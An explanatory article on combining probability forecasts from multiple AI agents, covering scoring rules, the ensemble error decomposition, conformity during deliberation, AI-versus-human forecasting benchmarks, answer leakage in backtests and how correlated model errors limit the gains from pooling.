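# Pooling forecasts from several AI agents without losing their independence

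## How pooling forecasts works and how it can fail

Pooling, or forecast aggregation, means combining several forecasts of the same event into one. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that when visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth guessed the weight of an ox, their combined estimate was less than 1% too high. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) recounts this result but casts doubt on how often crowds do so well.

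Researchers now pool forecasts from AI systems too. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can read a question about the future along with some news articles and answer with a probability. Each such run is an agent, and the agents whose answers go into one pooled forecast form a panel. A panel may use copies of one model or a mix of models. Either way, researchers hope the agents will make different mistakes, which partly cancel. Letting agents read one another's answers can lead them all to make the same mistake, which pooling doesn't cancel.

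### Scoring a forecast

A forecast on a yes/no question is a number p between 0 and 1. The question later resolves to an outcome y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) asked AI models whether the chat service Discord would announce plans for a stock-market listing before July 1, 2025. The question resolved no. The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, averaged over questions, so a forecast of 0.2 on the Discord question scores 0.04 and a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.64. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

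The measure comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, scored ten rain forecasts at 0.19, using a version that adds up the errors on both outcomes and so gives twice today's figure. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one day from another and said 30% each time would have scored 0.42. Stating the base rate, the share of cases that turn out yes, is a tougher comparison than a coin flip. This matters for AI forecasters because their test questions can resolve no much more often than yes. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, assembled 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, of which 23.2% resolved yes. Stating 23.2% every time scores 0.178 on that set, on today's scale. A panel that scores 0.19 there beats the coin flip but does worse than someone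 who knows only the base rate.

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes misplaced confidence much more than the Brier score does. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the help page of a large forecasting website, a forecast of 99% has a log loss of 0.01 if the event happens and 4.6 if it doesn't. Raising the forecast to 99.9% lowers the first figure to 0.001 and raises the second to 6.9. (Metaculus prints these as negative scores, where higher is better.) The same change raises the Brier penalty for being wrong only from 0.980 to 0.998.

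Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Some plausible scores lack this property. For example, if forecasters earned points equal to the probability they placed on the correct answer, someone who believed a die had a one-in-six chance of showing a six would average 0.72 points by saying so and 0.80 by saying 5%.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster says 80% on a hundred questions, about eighty should resolve yes. Calibration has limited value by itself. The unskilled rain forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated over those ten days but can't tell anyone which day to bring an umbrella. Brier made much the same point and added that forecasts near 0 or 1 are the most useful. Brier also compared 85 rain forecasts with how often it had rained and, because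 the two didn't match, suggested that the forecaster adjust the scale. Adjusting a whole series of forecasts in this way is called recalibration.

### Why the average beats its average member

If three agents forecast 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a question that resolves yes, their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.1167. The mean forecast is 0.7, and its squared error is 0.09. The difference of 0.0267 equals the spread of the forecasts, measured as their average squared distance from their mean.

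This is no accident of the numbers. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived the general rule in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. For n forecasts $p_i$ with mean $\bar p$,

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the agents' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts. To prove this, we write each agent's error $p_i - y$ as $(\bar p - y) + (p_i - \bar p)$, square it and average over agents. The cross term is zero because the deviations from the mean sum to zero, and rearranging the remaining terms gives the identity. Since the spread can't be negative, the pooled forecast's squared error is never larger than the agents' average squared error.

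The spread term does not depend on the outcome y. Had the question resolved no, the members' average error would have been 0.5167 and the pooled error 0.49, again a gain of 0.0267. Anyone can therefore compute the gain over the average member before the answer is known, but not the average error from which it is subtracted. Pooling gains nothing when the forecasts have no spread, and Krogh and Vedelsby remark that a million identical networks hold no more information than one.

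Beating the average member is a modest guarantee, though, because the mean can still be worse than most members. Suppose four agents forecast 0.9, one forecasts 0.1, and the event happens. The mean is 0.74, which is worse than four of the five forecasts. Its squared error of 0.068 is still well below the members' average of 0.17, because the one bad forecast raises that average. Reia and Fontanari examined almost 10,000 sets of forecasts by professional economists. The mean beat every individual in fewer than 2% of the sets and beat most individuals in fewer than 70%. Those economists were forecasting quantities such as national output rather than probabilities, but the same algebra applies.

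The identity also holds only for squared error paired with an arithmetic mean, and it fails if the median replaces the mean. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) derives the counterparts for other scores. For log loss, the matching average is a normalized geometric mean, which on yes/no questions is equivalent to averaging the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). For the three agents above, this gives 0.734 instead of 0.7, and its log loss is 0.076 lower than the agents' average log loss whichever way the question resolves. The plain mean also has a lower log loss than that average, but by 0.028 if the answer is yes and 0.196 if it is no, so its gain depends on the outcome as well as the forecasts.

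### Why more disagreement is not automatically better

A larger spread does not always reduce the pooled error. The two terms in the identity, the members' average error and the spread, are both calculated from the same forecasts, so changing a forecast to widen the spread can also raise the average error. If the first agent's answer changes from 0.5 to 0.2, the spread more than triples, from 0.027 to 0.087, but the pooled error rises from 0.09 to 0.16 because the average error rises by more than the spread does.

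Krogh and Vedelsby wrote that more disagreement helps as long as it does not increase the individual errors. Their experiment showed how hard that condition is to meet. They trained five small neural networks to reproduce a simple wave from 200 examples, hiding 40 examples from each network so that the five would differ. Hiding data also made each network less accurate. In the runs they reported, the combined error was the same as when no data was hidden, and in other set-ups it rose or fell. Wood and colleagues therefore treat diversity as one side of a trade-off and argue against maximizing it.

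Forecasting data are consistent with this. Reia and Fontanari found that when the economists' forecasts were more spread out, the crowd's error was larger. I think it is more likely that hard questions increase both than that disagreement causes the error, since forecasts a year ahead were about four times as spread out as forecasts for the current quarter and about three times less accurate.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) separates two properties that are often conflated as "diversity". Spread is how much the forecasts on one question differ. Error correlation is how far two forecasters go wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, and measuring it takes many resolved questions. Forecasts can differ on every question even when their errors are highly correlated. For example, three agents might answer 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on one question and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the next, always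 staying 0.1 apart. Their errors rise and fall together, and pooling gains only 0.007 per question.

### Agreement with and without new evidence

Conformity collapse occurs when agents that see one another's answers converge without new evidence, so that their errors become nearly the same and pooling gains little. In the earlier example, three agents forecast 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a question that will resolve yes. If they read one another's answers and the first agent has written the most confident paragraph, all three might move to 0.4 even though nobody has offered a new fact. Their average squared error would then be 0.36 and their spread zero, so the pooled error would also be 0.36, four times what it was before.

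If the three had agreed on 0.7 instead, the pooled error would have stayed at 0.09. Agreement by itself does not increase the pooled error on a given question. The damage depends on which value the agents agree on, and once they agree, no dissenting forecast remains to offset a bad one.

Agents' opinions can converge even without discussion, so measuring a collapse requires a comparison with agents left alone. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, had groups of 25 agents discuss contested topics for ten rounds, and paired each group with a run in which the same agents saw only their own earlier replies. The variance in the solo agents' opinions fell by 44% on average. The groups ended with less variance than their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 runs. The experiment used small models and questions with no right answer, so it measured lost variety but not lost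 accuracy. For forecasts, Li and colleagues found that when three agents read identical evidence and then deliberated, their disagreement fell by about three quarters and their errors became almost perfectly correlated.

A good discussion can also make forecasts converge. One of the questions in that study was whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say the word "nervous" during an appearance on *Saturday Night Live*. Three agents with partly different documents began with forecasts of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.22. The two high forecasts relied on an interview in which Carpenter had used the word. After the agents exchanged arguments and the documents behind them, but no probabilities, their forecasts were 0.28, 0.24 and 0.23. The answer was no. The variance of the forecasts fell from 0.051 to under 0.001, and the squared error of their mean fell from 0.29 to 0.06. Agents that debated the same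 question with identical evidence converged on 0.68, for a Brier score of 0.46.

A fall in spread is therefore not enough to distinguish justified convergence from collapse. Convergence is justified if the agents exchanged something that ought to change a forecast. In the Carpenter case, this was mostly an argument that using a word in an interview is weak evidence about one particular broadcast. In another case from Li and colleagues, on whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by November 30, it was closer to a fact. Two agents at 0.97 had counted the August summit in Alaska, while the third had documents that treated that summit as over, with no new one scheduled. The first two agents dropped below 0.1, and the answer was no.

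The case for or against letting agents talk to each other has to rest on many questions, because agents can reason sensibly from the information they have and still all be wrong. For example, three agents forecast whether the American football player Jaelan Phillips would change teams before a trading deadline. After discussion, their probabilities fell from between 0.18 and 0.27 to between 0.12 and 0.14, but the trade went through. None of their documents had mentioned trade talks.

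### The stages of an aggregation protocol

An aggregation protocol is the full procedure for getting from a question to one final number. It has up to seven stages. The fourth and fifth are optional, and a protocol without them only pools private forecasts.

1. Choosing the panel. The designer decides how many agents to run and on which models. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) compared groups of three copies of one model with groups made up of one GPT-5, one Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra agents may add little if their models resemble those already there, since Aitchison and colleagues found the forecasts of many leading models to be highly correlated.

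2. Distributing evidence. All agents can read the same documents, each can get its own, or each can run its own searches. Li and colleagues gave half of the documents to everyone and dealt out the rest, so that each of three agents read about two thirds of the total.

3. Collecting private forecasts. Each agent commits to a probability before it sees anyone else's. The choices here concern the instructions, such as whether to ask for a base rate first, and how many times to sample each model.

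4. Giving feedback. The feedback rule fixes what each agent sees of the others: nothing, a number, a summary, reasons, or documents. Human forecasting has such rules too. Metaculus hides the community's forecast at the start of many tournament questions, because people could otherwise earn decent scores by copying it.

5. Revising. The designer sets the number of rounds and what the agents should do with what they have read. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* they had to critique the reasoning in their group and explain any change of forecast. The instructions that Li and colleagues wrote told agents not to converge for the sake of agreement.

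6. Pooling. The candidates include the mean, the median and the average of log-odds, with equal or unequal weights.

7. Recalibrating. The pooled number can move away from the base rate, which forecasters call extremizing, or back towards it, which is shrinkage. Li and colleagues shrank towards 0.30, halving the distance for forecasts above that point and keeping four fifths of it for forecasts below. The Carpenter panel's mean of 0.25 became a final forecast of 0.26.

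## How accurate crowds of AI models have been

In the simplest protocols, each model forecasts alone, without feedback or revision, and the designer takes the mean or median of the answers. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this approach. It compared the median forecast of 12 language models with that of a 925-member human crowd on 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The AI crowd's Brier score was 0.20 and the human crowd's was 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI crowd did better than always answering 50%, by a statistically significant margin.

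This does not establish that the two crowds were equally accurate. A few confident misses can greatly change an average over 31 questions. If we treat the two crowds' scores as separate samples, the difference of 0.01 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.08. Forecasters care about much smaller differences than that. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model it tested, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. That is a gap of 0.02. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so cutting it from 0.08 to 0.02 would take about 500 questions. Comparing the crowds question by question would take fewer, since hard questions worsen both crowds' scores.

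The models were also biased towards "yes". Their forecasts averaged about 57%, although slightly fewer than half of the questions resolved yes. Pooling can't remove a bias that all the models share. If every model's forecast is ten points too high, the median is also ten points too high. A constant error of 0.12 adds 0.014 to a Brier score, which is more than the gap between the two crowds.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median and let them revise their forecasts. This improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and model forecasts would have improved it more. The models could adjust by a different amount on each question, and their adjustments were less accurate than giving the human median the same weight every time.

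### Better than whom?

A crowd's score can be compared with that of its average member, its best member or a human crowd, and people often treat success in one comparison as success in another. When the three agents that forecast 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 were pooled on a question that resolved yes, the pooled forecast had an error of 0.09, which was better than the average member's error but far worse than the best member's 0.01. A human crowd that forecast 0.75 would also have beaten the AI crowd, with an error of 0.0625.

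When a crowd's forecast is the mean of its members' forecasts and accuracy is measured by the Brier score, the crowd is guaranteed to beat its average member, so an experiment can only measure by how much. The average member is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise pick a model at random.

A crowd of models is not guaranteed to forecast more accurately than its best member. This comparison matters most to someone who could use only the strongest available model and save the cost of the others. The result also depends on when the researcher picks the best member, because the model with the best score after all the questions have resolved owes part of its lead to luck, and nobody could have been sure of choosing it beforehand. A fair test picks the best member on one set of questions and compares it with the crowd on another.

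Comparing a panel of AI models with a human crowd mixes the quality of the models with the benefit of pooling them. If a panel of strong models matches the crowd, each model might have done so alone. Comparing a single model with a human median has the reverse problem, because only the humans benefit from pooling. For this reason, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement called its comparison of one model with the superforecasters a bit unfair.

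### AI and human forecasters in 2026

Two ongoing tests compare AI systems with strong human forecasters on events that haven't happened yet. One is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. Half of its questions are about data series, such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, the institute projected from past trends that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that this had probably happened already. The top entry, from Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute interpreted the results as parity, not a lead for AI.

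Cassi's system is an ensemble that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyzes their reasoning and writes the final forecast, rather than simply averaging theirs. Three entries from the company Torchcast, which led an early ranking on the data questions alone, also use several agents. These results show that systems containing AI crowds can forecast well, but not how much the crowd contributes, because the systems also have better search and, in Torchcast's case, specially trained models.

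The human side of the comparison is weaker than it looks. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and have not forecast since, while AI developers keep improving their entries. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasting services, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new human round for fall 2026. Until the results of such a round are in, the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, counts only 57 resolved market questions from the human round, none of which the AI entries answered.

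A second problem is that the market questions come with a market price, which is already a pooled human forecast. An AI system that reads the price therefore starts with the human crowd's answer. Dominus measured how much this helps, using an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than that. As in the second study by Schoenegger and colleagues, models benefit from seeing a good human forecast but often use it less well than a mechanical rule would.

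Cassi's system, the best entry, scored 76.6, and the superforecasters, who had also seen prices, scored 75.6. The system therefore added something to the price rather than only copying it. Its one-point lead over the superforecasters means little because they answered so few questions.

Metaculus runs the other test, a recurring tournament called FutureEval. The competing AI systems, called bots, can't see the forecasts of Metaculus's professional human forecasters. The organizers pool each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions. The bot team's score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gave the actual outcome to the probability the human team gave it. A bot score of −10 means that the humans typically put about 10% more probability on the right answer.

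The top ten bots, as a team, scored −20.03 against human forecasters in the second quarter of 2025. Negative scores mean the humans did better. *FutureEval Spring Results* reported −1.25 for the early 2026 tournament, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reported −0.26, a difference of about 0.3% in the probability placed on the right answer. The humans' lead was not statistically significant in either 2026 tournament. In the spring, the bots scored −2.51 on the 63 yes/no questions and did better on questions with numerical answers.

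In the spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot on the shared questions, yet the two teams almost tied. Pooling seems to have helped the bots more than the humans, perhaps because the professionals could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, so each forecast already reflected some of what the others knew. The tournament wasn't designed to test this, and luck affects individual rankings more than team scores. By the summer, Wilson found that only four professionals outscored every bot.

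In August, AI agents competing against individual people were also holding five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament, which was still under way (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compared such tournaments to exhibition matches.

### When the best model beats the crowd

The Metaculus organizers ranked the bots on one set of questions and scored teams on another, which also allows a fair comparison between a team and its best member. In the spring results, the top-ranked bot alone scored −4.51 against the humans. Teams of the top two to top ten bots scored around −2, with differences too small to identify a best size. Adding bots beyond ten lowered the score until it levelled off at about 50 bots. The gap between large and small teams was wider in the summer, when Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots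 scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

A single bot often combines several forecasts already. Metaculus's own bots make five forecasts per question and combine them, and the spring winner also pooled several runs. The highest-placed bot with public code took the median of several leading models and included Grok, xAI's model, because its forecasts correlated less with the others. The gain from −4.51 to about −2 therefore came from pooling bots that had often already pooled forecasts themselves, so it is weak evidence of how much a team improves on a single run of one model.

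Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found that no combination of models, or of models and people, outperformed the best single model. They collected 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked several models which project in each pair would raise more. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to rank the projects, then compared the ranking with the money raised. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, and put about 79% of pairs in the right order. Human evaluators, including 346 managers and three trained investors, had rank correlations from 0.04 to 0.45.

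A short calculation shows when to expect this. Suppose two agents have root-mean-square errors a and b, where a is the smaller, and let ρ be the average product of their errors divided by ab. A ρ of 1 means that their errors are always in proportion. The squared error of their mean forecast is lower than that of the better agent when

$$\frac{a^2+b^2+2\rho ab}{4} < a^2, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad b^2+2\rho ab < 3a^2$$

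If the better agent has a Brier score of 0.10 and the correlation between the two agents' errors (ρ) is 0, adding the second agent helps as long as its own score is below 0.30. That limit falls to 0.17 when ρ is 0.5 and to 0.111 when ρ is 0.9, so at 0.9 the second agent has to be almost as good as the first. A crowd is less accurate than its best member when that member is much better than the rest or when the members share most of their errors. A modest amount of both together is also enough.

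On yes/no questions, ρ can't be negative. If the event happens, every forecast is either too low or exactly right, and if it doesn't, every forecast is either too high or exactly right. So one agent can't be too high while another is too low, as people can when they guess the weight of an ox. Two agents' errors still differ in size, and pooling benefits from that, but ρ reaches zero only if, on every question, at least one of them is exactly right.

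The math is different for rankings, but both conditions plausibly hold in the Kickstarter study. Gemini ranked projects far more accurately than the human evaluators did, so adding their judgments diluted its ranking. The models all read the same project information, so they were less likely to make different mistakes.

But this result is weaker evidence against pooling than it first appears. Csaszar and colleagues identified Gemini as the best model only after the projects closed. Several other models had correlations above 0.60, and with 30 projects a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.5 to 0.87. Someone choosing a model before the outcomes were known might well have picked a different one. Among the Metaculus bots, which had to qualify first, a small team of strong bots did at least as well as the favorite. Douven used 15 models to study whether past scores can do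 more than select the team, such as set each member's weight.

### When the test gives away the answer

ForecastBench, FutureEval and the Kickstarter study all collected forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. This is slow, so many researchers run backtests instead, asking a model to forecast past events as if from an earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that backtests can leak the answer in many ways. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides the leaks into two main types.

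The first is a leak through training data. A model trained on news articles published in June may have learned what happened in May, which would make its "forecast" for May partly recall. Researchers try to prevent this by using only questions that resolved after a model's training data ends. In a mixed panel, the models' training data usually end on different dates, so a question can be safe for one model and not for another. The model with the most recent data may then look like the best forecaster because its training data covered some of the outcomes.

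The second leak comes through the material an agent reads, most often search results. Restricting a search to pages dated before the forecast reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A publisher may update an old page without changing its date, and a search engine may rank old articles higher because of what happened later. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a researcher in 2026 tests a model only on questions that have already resolved, any question asking whether something will happen by 2030 must have resolved yes.

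Even small leaks of answers matter when forecasters' scores are close. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that an AI system's results on ForecastBench questions were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. Metaculus' review *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that this was a backtest on two rounds of questions. The system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111 (lower is better), and the system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. A forecaster with a score of 0.111 would need to learn the answers to only about 3% of typical questions to reach 0.108. An agent may read dozens of search results per question, so leaks in 1.65% of results could have revealed that many answers. The developers also tested the system on 64 markets whose outcomes were still unknown, but they compared it only with market prices and said that 64 markets were too few to separate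 the two.

Leaks can also bias a backtest that compares protocols. Suppose three agents forecast separately on a question that resolves yes, and one finds a page that reveals the answer. If that agent forecasts 1 and the others forecast 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the squared error is 0.16. If the agents exchange documents before answering, all three can learn the outcome and the error can fall to zero. Discussion would then appear to improve accuracy, but this gain could not occur in a real forecast because the outcome would not be known yet.

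## How similar the errors of different AI models are

The agents in a real panel fall somewhere between identical and fully independent. Statisticians describe where by calculating how many independent forecasters would be as accurate as the panel.

### The effective number of forecasters

Suppose that each of n agents has errors (forecast minus outcome) with variance σ² across questions, and that the errors of any two agents have correlation r. The variance of their average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n−1) covariances of rσ², so

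$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

Averaging m independent agents would give a variance of σ²/m. The panel is therefore equivalent to

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent agents. If r is 0, every agent counts in full, and if r is 1, the whole panel counts as one. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and never passes it.

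| Error correlation r | 3 agents count as | 12 agents count as | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.27 | 1.30 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Even when the correlation between their errors is only 0.2, twelve agents are worth fewer than four independent ones.

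Averaging forecasts from n agents removes a fraction (1−r)(1−1/n) of the error variance, where r is the correlation between their errors. A higher correlation reduces the maximum gain, which would come from averaging an unlimited number of similar agents. Whatever r is, three agents get two thirds of that maximum and five get 80%.

The formula covers only variance, so any bias the agents share adds to the error. It also assumes that every pair of agents is equally correlated, but real panels often contain clusters. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found that error correlations among models forecasting COVID-19 cases for a US government hub often exceeded 0.95 within a cluster but were much weaker, or even negative, between clusters. Suppose nine agents form three clusters of three, with correlations of 0.95 within a cluster and 0.3 between clusters. The nine agents are then equivalent to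 1.91 independent agents, while a panel of three, with one agent from each cluster, is equivalent to 1.88.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured the correlation r between the forecast errors of three 2024-generation models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models forecast 568 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. Each model received a question's title and background and returned a single number, without searching for news or explaining its reasoning. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs, with a mean of 0.77.

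Some of the questions had resolved as early as 2019, so the models may have learned the answers in training. Spiro set aside the 154 questions that all three models got right with extreme confidence, and the mean correlation on the rest was 0.78. This filter would remove easy questions as well as leaked ones, but the high correlation does not seem to depend on leaks.

Spiro puts the effective size of the panel at about 1.3 and concludes that consulting all three models is only marginally more informative than consulting one. The formula gives 1.18 for three agents, since 1.3 is the maximum for any number of agents. But Spiro's conclusion is too pessimistic. From the scores, biases and correlations that Spiro reports, we calculate that the mean of the three forecasts would have had a Brier score of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three, and an average of 0.175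 for the models individually. The improvement of 0.025 over the models' average is larger than the 0.02 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. The pooled forecast would still have been much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd, which scored 0.084 on the same questions.

Multiple-choice tests provide evidence on many more models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. This prevents two accurate models from looking similar just because both are usually right. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, which had more answer options, the figures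 were 42% and 13%.

Even independent models would agree on wrong answers more often than random picking predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce agreement, since models that gave the correct answer would all be marked wrong. Neither explanation easily accounts for the most extreme case, in which a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The two models have no publicly stated connection.

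Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models more likely to agree on wrong answers. Coming from the same company raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points in the larger set of models and 2 in the smaller one. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, it rose by 5 points in the larger set and by more than 13 in the smaller. A designer who fills a panel with the most accurate models available should therefore expect their remaining mistakes to be more alike.

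*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote cannot identify which one.

### Why shared outcomes exaggerate the similarity

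Unlike with exam answers, whether a forecast turns out right depends partly on luck. Two forecasters who say 50% on every question both have an error of −0.5 when the answer is yes and +0.5 when it is no, so their errors correlate perfectly. If one of them always said 30% instead, their errors would still correlate perfectly, even though their forecasts would differ by 20 points on every question.

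To see how much this matters, suppose that each event has some chance θ of happening, given everything that anyone could know when the forecast is due. An agent's error then has two parts:

$$p_i-y=(p_i-\theta)+(\theta-y)$$

An agent's forecast error is the sum of its own misjudgment and luck, and the luck is the same for every agent on the panel. If luck has variance u, and the agents' misjudgments each have variance v and are uncorrelated with one another, the correlation between two agents' errors is u/(u+v).

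With u at 0.10 and v at 0.02, the correlation between the agents' errors is 0.83, even though their misjudgments are independent. By the formula, three such agents are equivalent to 1.13 independent ones. This is accurate for the total Brier score, which pooling lowers only from 0.12 to 0.107. But nobody could have scored better than 0.10 on these questions, so only 0.02 of the original score was avoidable. Pooling removes two thirds of that, as expected with three independent agents.

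A correlation of 0.77 is therefore not enough to show that models reason alike. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported within human crowds, and calls the models' figure three to five times higher. That comparison would be fair only if the human figure came from yes/no questions with a similar amount of luck. Two unbiased forecasters with Brier scores of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.2 would share only 0.03 of that score, so luck could contribute at most 0.03, and few sets of real forecasting questions are that predictable.

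### Better measures of similarity

The difference between two agents' errors equals the difference between their forecasts, because the outcome cancels. If D is the average squared difference between forecasts over all pairs of n agents, then averaging the forecasts gives a squared error that is lower than the average member's by (1−1/n)D/2 on average. This gain is the spread term in Krogh and Vedelsby's identity. For Spiro's three models, D is about 0.077, which corresponds to a typical difference of 28 percentage points between two models' forecasts. Spiro describes the three as a single oracle with noise, but the noise is large. One poor forecaster can also make D large, so designers need to check each agent's accuracy too.

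Luck is hard to remove directly because nobody observes the true probability θ. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) compares forecasts with outcomes instead, to avoid the controversial idea of a "true" probability. A good outside forecast, such as a market price or a human crowd's median, can roughly stand in for θ. The Metaculus crowd's score of 0.084 includes both luck and the crowd's own misjudgments, so luck should contribute no more than about 0.084 to the variance and covariance of the models' errors. The errors of Spiro's models had an average variance of 0.163 and an average covariance of 0.125. Subtracting 0.084 from both leaves 0.079 and 0.041, a correlation of about 0.5. If luck contributed less, the correlation would be higher.

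This rough estimate suggests that the models shared much of their avoidable error, although it counts anything that the crowd knew and the models didn't as a shared misjudgment. At that correlation, three agents count as about 1.5 independent agents, and twelve count as about 1.8.

A shuffling test can separate shared misjudgment from shared difficulty. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among items that people had found about equally hard. This preserves each model's error rate and the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between models. The average correlation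 fell to 0.06, so difficulty as people experience it explains only a small part of the similarity. Forecasting researchers could run the same test by shuffling forecasts among questions with similar market prices and the same outcome.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the common measures and found a gap in each. Correlating right and wrong answers ignores both the model's confidence and which wrong answer it chose. Measures of distance between probability distributions include confidence but don't adjust for accuracy, so two accurate models look similar merely because both favor the right answer. Their own measure, CAPA, is

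$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models agree if each picks an answer at random according to its stated probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. A value of 0 means no more agreement than accuracy alone would produce.

CAPA works better for exam questions than for forecasts, because models often answer exam questions with near certainty. Two identical agents that always say 50% get a κ of 0, and two identical, perfectly calibrated agents that say 90% on half of the questions and 10% on the other half get only 0.39. A low value can therefore reflect justified uncertainty instead of independence. For a forecasting panel, D and the correlation after subtracting a crowd or market forecast are easier to interpret.

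### Choosing a panel

If agents' errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would contain the most accurate agents, but when errors are correlated, a weaker agent can improve the panel more than a stronger one. Aitchison and colleagues tested this on 113 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters that resolved between May and July 2025. They used four general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5, and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b further trained on forecasting questions. A search stage gathered evidence first, and then each model made three forecasts per question.

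The researchers considered every team of five forecasts per question with no more than three from any one model, which gave 101 teams. They limited each team's mean forecast to between 5% and 95% and scored it on a logarithmic scale where always saying 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The best team used two forecasts from the specially trained model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi.

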